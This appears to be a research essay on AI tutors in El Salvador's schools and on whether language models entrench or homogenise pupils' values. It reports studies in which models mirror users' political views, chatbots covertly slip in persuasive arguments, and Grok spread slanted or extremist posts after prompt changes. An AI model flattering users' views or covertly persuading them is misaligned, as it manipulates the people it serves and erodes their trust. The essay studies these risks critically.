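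On 11 December 2025 xAI (2025) announced that it would bring its chatbot, Grok, to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils in El Salvador over the next two years. The tutoring would be "curriculum-aligned" and would adjust to each pupil's pace, preferences and mastery. President Nayib Bukele called the country "a testbed for innovation", and xAI invited other governments to get in touch.

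Most of the new money comes from a US$501 million World Bank loan, approved in March 2026, for a programme covering grades 2 to 11, roughly ages 8 to 17 (World Bank, 2026). Dinero's *Assembly approves over US$501 million to modernize education system with technology* reports that 56 of the Legislative Assembly's 60 members voted to ratify it. The bank pays out as the education ministry makes progress on learning in reading and maths, effective use of technology, and stronger institutions. The ministry therefore has a financial reason to get pupils using the technology, but none to check how a tutor handles history.

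In June 2026, 1,198 pupils from the pilot schools took PISA for Schools, a version of the test the OECD uses to compare 15-year-olds across countries. They scored above the national average and about level with Germany's and Sweden's 2022 scores. *El Salvador Expands AI Education Program to More Than 1,000 Schools* (El Salvador in English, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 schools had joined by September and that Bukele was aiming for every public school within 18 months. In October, Estrategia & Negocios reported a target of about 500,000 pupils, half the figure in xAI's announcement.

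### Which tutor the pilot schools used

*Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Bukele replied to a post by Musk and promised "fantastic news" about Grok in schools. The test results came out the following month, but the 171 schools probably did not use Grok for the whole pilot, which started several months before the agreement with xAI.

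El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* names three suppliers: xAI's Grok, the American company Kira Learning and the South Korean company I Hate Flying Bugs. It does not specify which of them supplied the pilot schools, and the World Bank's announcement of the loan names no AI supplier. Some of the schools may have switched to Grok during 2026, or used more than one product.

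The uncertainty matters for values as well as test scores. To find out whether the tutor had changed pupils' opinions, researchers would first need to know which model and version the pupils had used, and what instructions it had been given. Nearly all the students in the Chinese study could recognise their old textbook by its cover, but Salvadoran pupils may never have known which model was answering them.

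### Why the tutor cannot take credit for the scores

Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026) reports Bukele's statement that the government chose the 171 schools because they had good enough buildings and internet connections and communities willing to try the new model, rather than at random. Bukele accepted that this creates a selection effect in the results. The test also covered only about seven pupils per school, and Bitcoin News, which is not the strongest source, describes them as volunteers. If keen pupils were more likely to volunteer, the scores would overstate even what the pilot schools achieved.

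The size of the gap also suggests that selection played a large part. El Salvador's national averages in PISA 2025 were 346 in maths, 366 in reading and 385 in science. (El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) swaps the maths and science scores, but the gains it gives since 2022, 3 points in maths and 12 in science, fit the 2022 scores of 343 and 373 only in the order used here.) Germany's 2022 averages were 475, 480 and 492. Pupils level with Germany would be 107 to 129 points above El Salvador's national averages, and the OECD treats about 20 points as a typical year of learning. It is hard to believe that a year or so with a tutor put pupils more than five years ahead. Much of the gap probably existed before the pilot began.

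Other parts of the reform could also have raised scores. The pilot schools received teacher training, new materials, equipment and closer monitoring. Teacher attendance also rose (El Salvador in English, 2026), and pupils may learn more from having a teacher present than from any software. The president stresses in *Nayib Bukele* (El Salvador in English, 2026) that the results do not show that AI tutors alone raised the scores.

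Separating these causes would take an experiment, and researchers are running some in other countries. In the Dominican Republic, they are randomly assigning maths teachers in 400 schools to receive access to AI platforms, according to the trial's registration, *The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning*. The trial is due to finish in January 2027. El Salvador could still do something similar, because thousands of its schools are waiting for the programme. If the ministry drew lots to decide which schools went first, researchers could compare pupils' opinions as well as their maths. The group available for comparison will shrink each month of the 18-month rollout.

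### Who decides what the tutor tells pupils

A sixteen-year-old in San Salvador might ask the tutor whether the state of exception is justified. The government has used these emergency powers to jail suspected gang members since 2022. Bukele's campaign against the gangs is very popular, but Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) notes that many people question the policy over alleged human rights violations. The pupil might also ask about the civil war that ended in 1992. The government is not neutral on that either, since Bukele called both the war and the peace accords a farce in 2020.

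The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) mentions the government's new school rules on discipline and courtesy, and its ban on inclusive language, meaning Spanish forms that avoid using the masculine for everyone. If a pupil writes "todes" instead of "todos", the tutor can correct it, explain the dispute or let it pass. Each response takes some position, even if nobody at the ministry or xAI has thought about it.

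The two partners formally share control of the system, which they are developing together. Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo* reports that the tutor will follow the national curriculum. The ministry therefore chooses the topics, while xAI trains the model. But a curriculum cannot cover every follow-up question, so the system prompt or the model's training will shape the answer when a pupil asks, for example, whether peace justified the amnesty for war crimes.

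In Peru, the quality of results depended less on how advanced the model was than on the teaching frameworks, instructions and rubrics around it, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026). If the same were true of values, whoever wrote the Salvadoran system prompt would have more influence than xAI's engineers. But the finding is about the quality of teaching, and a model may follow an instruction to give hints more reliably than an instruction to be fair about a war.

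In a joint press release, reprinted in AI Spectrum India's *El Salvador and xAI Launch First Nationwide AI-Powered Education System*, the two partners promised "governance, auditing, and safety frameworks" for AI in classrooms. Neither appears to have published an audit of the tutor's answers on history, government or morals. The partners also called Grok "a maximally truth-seeking AI companion". Truth-seeking is a reasonable aim for factual questions, such as the date of a massacre, but it does not settle moral ones, such as whether an amnesty was fair.

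Salvadoran law leaves most of this to the partners. The National Artificial Intelligence Agency (ANIA) issued rules, *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025), that took effect on 2 September 2025, according to PwC's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnología* (2025). The rules require operators to register AI systems that play the main part in certain important decisions, which in education are admission, grading at scale, progression and professional certification. The list does not include explaining the civil war to a child. If the tutor also decided whether pupils moved up a year, the operator would have to register it and test it for bias, but an evaluation of those decisions need not cover its history lessons.

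The agency is not allowed to demand source code, model weights or raw training data, or to force an outside audit of them, even for registered systems. Measures to govern what generative AI produces for the public are "completely optional". The agency's advisory committee has reserved seats for health, finance and security, but none for education.

These limits apply to the agency and would not stop the ministry from including a duty to test the tutor in its contract with xAI. Researchers could ask the tutor a thousand questions about the civil war without access to the model's weights, but they would need pupil accounts and permission to publish their findings.

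### How one change at a supplier reaches every user

When El Salvador announced the agreement, the Associated Press (2025) noted in *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI* that earlier that year xAI had taken down "inappropriate posts" by Grok, which appeared to include praise for Hitler. This was one of two well-known lapses in 2025, and xAI publicly explained both.

In May, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network, including posts about baseball. xAI said somebody had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could check them.

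The posts praising Hitler came in July. xAI blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that made the bot prone to repeat views from other users' posts, including extremist ones. Its instructions were to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Both the May and July changes began with an edit to software that all the bot's users shared, but the May change imposed one slant on everybody, while the July change was closer to mirroring.

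Both lapses affected the Grok account on X and might not have affected a Salvadoran tutor. xAI said the July fault was separate from the underlying language model, so a school product with its own instructions would not necessarily have had it. A change to the model itself would be harder to avoid. The ministry could keep using an older version until it had tested the new one, but only if its contract allowed this and it had staff who could run the tests.

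The lapses were also easy to catch because Grok's replies on X were public and outrageous, and users noticed within hours. A tutor replies to one child at a time. If an update made it slightly more favourable to the state of exception, few pupils would notice anything odd, and none could compare its new replies with those another pupil got last month. Such a slant could last for years, which makes it more worrying for lock-in than a scandal that lasts 16 hours.

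### China's written rules for AI content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires those who provide or use these services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or undermines national unity. The measures cover services offered to the public, so a company selling an AI tutor to Chinese families has to comply. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

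China's cybersecurity standards committee turned this into a test in a technical document published in 2024. Developers must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. They must also show that the model refuses no more than 5% of a separate set of questions it ought to answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history. A developer therefore cannot pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question, because on many political subjects it has to give an answer that is acceptable to the state.

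Several Chinese companies compete to sell language models, but the law pushes them all towards the same answers on these questions, so having many suppliers does not guarantee a range of views. A Chinese AI tutor's slant would also probably reinforce the approved syllabus.

Unlike China, which publishes its requirements, El Salvador has no rule on which values AI systems must promote. This leaves more room for disagreement, and a Salvadoran tutor may well criticise the government when a pupil asks it to. But parents and journalists have no published standard to hold the tutor to. The ministry or xAI could achieve a result similar to China's on a single topic by adding a sentence to the system prompt, and ANIA's rules would not require them to tell anyone.

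### How a tutor compares with a textbook

| | Printed textbook | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of revision | Years; China took from 2004 to 2010 to replace its politics textbooks | Hours, if the operator edits the system prompt or the supplier updates the model |
| Uniformity | The same words for every pupil, though teachers add their own | Different words for each pupil, possibly with the same slant throughout |
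| Visibility to parents | Anyone can read the whole book | Parents see their own child's conversations at most |
| Adaptation to the pupil | None, except through the teacher | Adjusts to level and pace, and possibly to opinions |
| Number of suppliers | Often one approved book per subject in a country | A few models, which many countries may share |

A ministry that discovered an AI tutor was making a false claim about the civil war could correct it for every pupil that afternoon, whereas a printed error may stay in classrooms for years. A government could also change the tutor's account of the war shortly before an election and change it back afterwards. Old copies of a textbook would be evidence of such a change, but a tutor leaves evidence only if someone keeps dated records of its instructions and replies.

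It is hard to judge whether the tutor gives all pupils the same slant, because replies can share a slant even when their wording differs, and similarly worded replies can leave out different things. A parent who compares two replies may conclude that the tutor is balanced or biased largely because of which replies they happened to see. Telling a consistent slant from ordinary variation would take hundreds of replies, and few parents will collect that many.

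xAI promised that the tutor would adjust to each pupil's preferences. This would be harmless if it meant using football to explain fractions, but the tutor would be mirroring pupils' political views if it left out criticism of the president for those who dislike hearing it.

Unlike a library book, an AI tutor keeps a record of what a pupil asks about, which creates another problem when the state runs the tutor. Global Voices reports that in 2021 businesspeople, journalists and activists complained that Chivo Wallet, a government-backed app, had used their personal data without permission, and that hackers broke into government institutions several times in 2024. A pupil who knows this may decide not to ask the tutor about the state of exception.

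An AI tutor hardly increases supplier concentration within a country whose ministry already approves a single textbook, but it could increase concentration across countries. China's politics textbooks influenced only Chinese students, whereas xAI wants other governments as customers. If ten governments adopted Grok with similar instructions, children in all ten countries would share whatever slant the model has on questions their own curricula do not cover.

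### How much pupils use AI tutors

All of this matters only if pupils talk to the tutor, and the announced number of schools does not show whether they do. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor. The gains were small and resembled those from Khan Academy without a tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, even though it was readily available. El Salvador's pilot may have done better, since teachers built the tools into a wider reform and someone monitored their use, but the published results do not include hours of conversation per pupil.

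Using the tutor for maths would not be enough either. The hypothetical civics lesson raised support for a view by 9 percentage points when every pupil took it. If a tutor were equally persuasive but only one pupil in twenty asked it about the subject, support would rise by less than half a point. Unlike a compulsory lesson, a tutor reaches only the pupils who ask, unless the ministry sets political topics as tutor exercises or the slant appears in reading passages and word problems.

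The length of schooling sets another limit. The average Salvadoran completes 7.4 years of education, according to El Salvador INFO's *El Salvador’s Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration*. That average includes adults who left school long ago, and today's children may stay longer. Still, if pupils can use the tutor only through school, many would lose access in their mid-teens, when they start to take an interest in political questions.

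General chatbots have no such limit, and young people ask them about more than homework. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (OPB, 2026) describes a Common Sense Media survey which found that nearly half of US children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or AI companion. These figures count anyone who has done so even once, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens.

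A question about whether to forgive a friend or obey a parent involves values far more directly than a question about fractions. Pupils may therefore get most of their exposure to an AI's values at home, from using the general models that tutoring companies build on, and a ministry's contract with its supplier does not cover that use.

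## The political and cultural values that language models express

The second condition for lock-in is that tutors share a slant or mirror their users. In research from 2026, most leading models leaned the same way on many political and cultural questions, and most also shifted their answers towards the user's views. The size of both effects varied by model and topic.

### Whether different models take the same political positions

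Researchers have repeatedly found that most leading models lean left of centre. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopaedias, summarises this research and calls the evidence on xAI's Grok mixed. Some tests put Grok with the left-leaning majority, but another found it the only right-leaning model of eight. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models across 20 role-played scenarios, from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its scores varied so widely that this rightward lean could be due to chance.

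Pupils are more likely to ask a model for help with an essay than to give it a political test. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested six models on writing tasks before Sweden's September election. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech or a letter. Another model classified each text, and the researchers scored it from −2 (argues only against the proposal) to +2 (argues only for it).

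Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral supported much the same proposals, although their developers are American, Chinese and French. A country that licensed all four would get less variety than it might expect, at least on Swedish issues. On 77 of the 107 proposals, most of GPT's answers were balanced. Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged about 0.

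These scores are better evidence of how models differ than of what any one model favours. On average, the five models other than Grok argued both for introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and for repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although the two proposals are politically opposed. These models seem to have argued mostly for whatever proposal they were given. Grok took the conservative side on both. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but the gaps between parties were too small to rule out chance.

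The models were also easy to redirect. When asked for the case against a proposal, each model argued against it at least 97% of the time on average. A pupil who asks for opposing arguments will therefore usually get them, so a default slant most influences pupils who do not think to ask.

### How models' advice compares with local values

A tutor sold in many countries could also favour one culture's values. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, using prompts that represented users in ten countries. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (puts family and community first) to 5 (puts the individual first). Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's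 beliefs.

The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist overall. Across topics, the gap was widest on women's careers after marriage and on arranged marriage, at about 1.8 points each. On challenging a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers.

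Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes in the training text. A simpler explanation is that the models gave everyone moderately individualist advice, which would be too individualist for Nigeria and not individualist enough for Japan. The size of the gaps is also uncertain, because the study used a single survey question as the benchmark for each dilemma. For example, it compared advice on arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce.

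An Indian girl who asked one of these models about working after marriage would probably get an answer close to what the facilitators in Haryana taught. People will disagree about whether that is good. The state government had agreed to the Haryana classes, but nobody in India decided that the models should give this advice.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found a similar lean using ordinary survey questions on subjects such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. They used the answers to place models on a well-known map of the world's cultures. Ten of the twelve models answered enough questions to be placed, and all ten fell in the self-expression half, where English-speaking and Protestant European countries cluster. The models' exact positions were much less reliable. Making the instructions friendlier or more combative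 moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. The results are therefore good enough evidence of a broad Western lean, but not that a model "thinks like" a particular country.

### What models prefer in education itself

Models also show preferences about how to teach. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) had 23 experts rate 48 principles for AI in teaching, and they reached consensus on 29. Autenrieth then wrote three short scenarios for each of the 48 principles: one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. GPT-5.1 chose between every pair of the 144 scenarios ten times, making 102,960 choices.

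The model's choices were highly consistent. If it chose one scenario over a second and the second over a third, it almost always chose the first over the third. It ranked a tutor that adapts automatically to a visual impairment highest and one that presents Western culture as superior lowest. The model mostly matched the experts where they agreed with one another, for example on letting pupils discover patterns and tolerating mistakes.

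GPT-5.1 also showed clear preferences on questions that divided the experts. Of the 17 experts who answered a follow-up question, only one wanted AI to give pupils emotional support directly. Eight wanted it to notice stress and refer the pupil to a human, and eight thought the right approach depended on the situation. The model chose scenarios about emotions more often than those on any other theme. The experts were also divided on whether a tutor should actively pass on values or stay neutral. The model firmly rejected false balance, the practice of presenting two positions as equally well supported when they are not.

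That ranking of themes could partly reflect how Autenrieth wrote the scenarios, since a theme with mild bad examples would win more comparisons. The study also tested only one model, in German, and the model's choices between two descriptions may not predict how it teaches. If they do, these preferences would affect every subject. For example, a tutor that asks "What do you notice?" before explaining an algebra rule follows one view of education, and some families and school systems would prefer the rule first.

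In *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reflect teachers' views on AI in education, using a survey of 278,383 teachers. Opinions differed greatly between countries. Teachers in Vietnam saw large benefits and few risks, while teachers in France and most Nordic countries were much more cautious. The team put the same questions to models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, running each with more and with less step-by-step reasoning.

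All of the models overstated the benefits that teachers see in AI, and most overstated the risks too. The typical simulated teacher saw both very large benefits and very large risks, a combination that no country's teachers showed. Telling the model which country its teacher came from helped little. Gemini was a partial exception because it ranked countries by perceived benefit fairly well, but its scores were still far from the teachers' own.

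Models that blur the differences between countries could make professional opinion more uniform if ministries or teachers rely on them for advice. But this audit covers opinions about AI, so it cannot show whether models also blur differences in the moral or political values that reach pupils.

### How answers shift towards the user

A model's average political lean can hide large differences between the answers two users receive. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. Most of the scripted users spent seven messages chatting and revealing their opinion on a topic, while some revealed nothing. The user then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for an answer. Two models scored the replies. For abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in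 all cases).

| System | Abortion answers that took no side | Lowest and highest average score across five kinds of user, when it took a side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Small shift towards the user, based on few answers |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

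GPT mirrored users' views but also had a slant. It scored 6.8 when it knew nothing about the user, told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, and offered strong conservatives a compromise. A tutor that behaved like this would confirm a liberal child's view and pull a conservative child towards the middle. Claude took a side in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, though not always their side, and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

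Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if it sets out both sides without choosing one. A teacher may want a tutor to do this, so the high refusal rates are not necessarily a fault. But DeepSeek and Mistral usually declined to answer the direct question at the end even though they had increasingly agreed with the user's earlier remarks.

Mirroring was weaker on questions with a clear factual or moral answer. All six systems condemned Nazism even when users sympathised with it. On climate change, four gave sceptics and non-sceptics almost the same answer. Nearly half of Gemma's answers to sceptics took no side, and Grok's answers moved some way towards the sceptics' position.

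A model's answer can shift even if a pupil hasn't stated their politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They changed one thing at a time and measured each model's position on a five-point scale.

- Swapping loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", moved the average answer by 0.74 points.
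- Building opposing assumptions into the question, such as that immigrants strain public services or that they help the economy, moved it by 1.14 points.
- Describing the user as conservative or liberal moved it by between 0.61 and 1.48 points, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

Swapping the terms reversed the side a model supported in 17% of cases for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4% for the three closed ones. The figure for assumptions needs more caution, because a model that discusses the point a user raises has not necessarily changed its position. Each test was also a single question, so the study cannot show what happens over months with a tutor that remembers its pupil.

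Better models will not necessarily mirror political views less. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) showed models a few political questions already answered from the left or the right, then asked new ones. Larger and newer models applied the ideology of those answers more reliably than smaller or older ones did. This shows what models can do when given such examples, but developers can still train them not to do it. In most of the models tested, system prompt instructions to take a left-wing or right-wing role had little effect, which suggests that an operator cannot rely on a short instruction to set a tutor's politics.

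*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models given a political questionnaire adapt their answers to the kind of person they infer is asking. Some of the left-of-centre lean may come from this adaptation, which would make it weaker evidence of what a conservative family's child would hear from an AI tutor.

### Why training on human approval can produce mirroring

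Language models probably learn to agree with users during the stage of training that uses people's ratings because, as Timoneda explains, raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user.

Suppose 100 raters ask a model who caused a civil war. Sixty blame the government, forty blame the rebels, and each prefers an answer that matches their own opinion. If nothing in the question reveals the rater's opinion, an answer that blames the government is preferred 60% of the time. If the wording does reveal it, an answer that agrees with the rater is always preferred. Training on these ratings can therefore teach a model to blame the government by default, but to agree with users whose views it can infer. Real raters are less partisan than this, and developers give them written guidelines.

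Approval may not be the only cause. Text that uses the phrase "illegal immigrants" often argues for stricter policies, so a model could learn the association in its first stage of training, before anyone rates its answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not compare models at different stages, so their results cannot show which stage is responsible.

Developers seem able to restrain mirroring. Timoneda also had users reveal whether they liked pineapple on pizza, and all six systems moved towards the user's taste, including Gemma, which had never taken a side on abortion. The restraint can also change with an update. When Grok 3, tested in February, took a side on abortion, it leaned towards the user's view for both liberals and conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. With refusals counted as neutral, the average score hardly changed, from 5.1 to 4.7, so a school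 that tracked only the average would probably have missed the change.

### One history question under each pattern

Suppose a province tried to break away from its country 25 years ago, and historians still argue about who caused the war that followed. The government had abolished the province's parliament, and the separatists had attacked police posts. Two fifteen-year-olds in the same class ask an AI tutor for help with an essay on the war's causes. One had a grandfather in the army and the other had one among the separatists.

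A tutor with a shared slant gives both pupils much the same account. It might open with the abolished parliament, call it the main cause, and mention the police posts near the end as a response. The separatist's grandchild reads what the family already says, while the soldier's grandchild reads a challenge to their own family's account and may be persuaded or argue back. If this happens in every school and enough pupils are persuaded, the country's opinions about the war become homogenised, even if the tutor's account is wrong.

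A mirroring tutor's answers depend on how pupils word their questions. The soldier's grandchild asks why the terrorists started the war, and the reply opens with the police posts, while the separatist's grandchild asks why the army attacked the province, and the reply opens with the parliament. Even if every sentence in both replies is true, each pupil finishes with better arguments for what the family already believed and without having read the other side's best case. Their views remain as varied as before, but both pupils have become less likely to change their minds, which is entrenchment. Wars may be especially prone to this. Of the topics Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested, loaded terms moved answers most on the war in Gaza, by 1.1 points.

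Parents are more likely to notice the shared slant than mirroring. The soldier's family would read the tutor's account, disagree with it and perhaps complain to the school. Under mirroring, each family would read a reply it agreed with and have no reason to complain. The pupils would notice only if they compared their replies. A teacher could have the class ask the tutor the same neutrally worded question and read the answers aloud, though a tutor with a memory might still tailor them.

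### How much of this reaches ordinary lessons

Survey-style questions may reveal little about how a model would tutor, because Nguyen and Ahmad found that the tone of an instruction could greatly change a model's answers. Timoneda also cites research in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. This objection applies less to the Swedish writing tasks, the requests for advice and the long conversations, which are much closer to what a pupil might type. Still, the people in all these tests were invented, and none of the models was working as a tutor with a school's instructions and course material.

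The sceptic could add that much teaching covers mathematics or reading. A pupil who practises fractions gives a tutor few political clues and has little reason to ask for its opinions. In such lessons, the tutor's preferences about how to teach probably matter more than its political slant. Reading is less clear-cut, because somebody has to choose the passages, and a story about a daughter who defies her parents carries a different message from one about a daughter who obeys them.

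Jeripity Venkata cites an Anthropic analysis of about 308,000 real conversations, in which Claude expressed values in roughly 35% of exchanges. The conversations were with the general public, and the share in tutoring could be far lower.

Few studies have looked for slanted values in the output of real tutors or lesson planners. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, does list misleading or biased accounts of history and ethics among its harms, along with replies that present the tutor as unquestionably correct. Research on lesson plans has mostly examined other qualities. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) reviews several studies, including one of 18 seventh-grade plans that covered literature and social studies, which mainly judged whether plans were coherent, fitted the curriculum and got their facts right.

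In *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025), two lesson designers reviewed lessons that a model wrote, and both reported seeing no biased or offensive material. This is mildly reassuring about crude bias, but two people could easily miss a subtler slant, such as which side's reasons usually come first.

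## Experiments on whether chatbots change people's views

The third condition for lock-in is that language models change people's minds, which a model can fail to do even if it leans to one side. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different instructions. Chatbots instructed to persuade can shift opinions substantially in about 15 minutes, though most of the shift fades within months. A chatbot that subtly included arguments in its responses during eight weeks of ordinary use had hardly any effect.

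### A hidden slant over eight weeks

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the closest test of a tutor with an undisclosed slant, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that, without announcing it, argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

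Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. On a yes/no question about the policy, the hidden arguments shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.034 SD. The true effect of the hidden arguments may therefore be zero or perhaps three times the measured effect, which would still be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

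The average includes people who rarely or never asked about anything related to the policy. A pupil taking a history course will study the land reform because it is on the syllabus, so the study probably understates the effect a slant could have there.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the strong effects in studies have not carried over to the real world. In schools, however, a teacher can assign a conversation with a chatbot as homework. If every pupil had to spend fifteen minutes discussing the land reform with a slanted tutor, the effect might be closer to the 21-point result.

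The hidden chatbot also argued against every user, which is the opposite of mirroring. A tutor with a shared slant would agree with some pupils and disagree with others. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* suggests that these two groups would react differently. Chatbots that tried to weaken people's political views lowered their confidence in those views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that chatbots could strengthen views people already held. A shared slant might therefore mainly affect pupils who disagree with it, which would favour homogenisation. Mirroring could still cause entrenchment by leaving out opposing arguments, even if it did not make pupils more confident.

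Whether the slant is intended also matters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that discussed an issue with their natural lean to models instructed to argue for one side. The instructions clearly increased persuasion. The natural lean had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. An operator's instructions may therefore be a bigger risk than the left-of-centre lean that most models share, at least over a short conversation.

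### How persuasive the best models are

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give an idea of the most a chatbot can change people's views. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the AI raised agreement by about 13.9 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9.

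Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Some of these people would have given a different answer the second time anyway, so 48% is not the share the AI persuaded.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the team limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. A tutor that gives short hints and asks questions, as ChatGPT's study mode is supposed to, might therefore persuade less than one that lectures.

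False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants whose partner made more inaccurate claims were barely more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up. The participants were adults discussing their own country's policies, and a pupil new to a subject is unlikely to be better at noticing false claims.

Persuasiveness also varies between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A ministry's choice of supplier could therefore affect both the direction of a tutor's slant and how much it sways students.

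The AI also changed what people did. In a further experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, it persuaded participants to give Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the comparison group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence. An earlier study by the same team, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But the conversations that change attitudes most do not always change behaviour most, so a test of a tutor would need to measure both.

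### How long the effects last

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) resurveyed participants one month after they talked to a chatbot and found that 36–42% of the effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues waited five to ten months before surveying people again. Among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the team offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later.

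Pupils could have many such conversations, and we don't know whether the effects would add up. Suppose each monthly conversation with a tutor raises agreement by 13 points, and 40% of the total gain survives from each month to the next. The gain just after each conversation would level off at about 22 points, because each month's fading would then cancel out the 13 points added by the next conversation. Three months after the last conversation, less than 2 points would be left. On these assumptions, a tutor could maintain a change in opinion while pupils used it, but it wouldn't meet the fourth condition, which requires the change to last after lessons stop.

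That calculation underestimates the long-run effect, because a small part of the effect seems to fade much more slowly. If every conversation added 2 points that lasted for years, the total could become large. The eight-week experiment is some evidence against such a build-up, but its arguments were hidden and perhaps infrequent.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Pupils often use AI to help them write, and may pay less attention to its opinions when they are trying to finish an essay. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, always in favour of one side.

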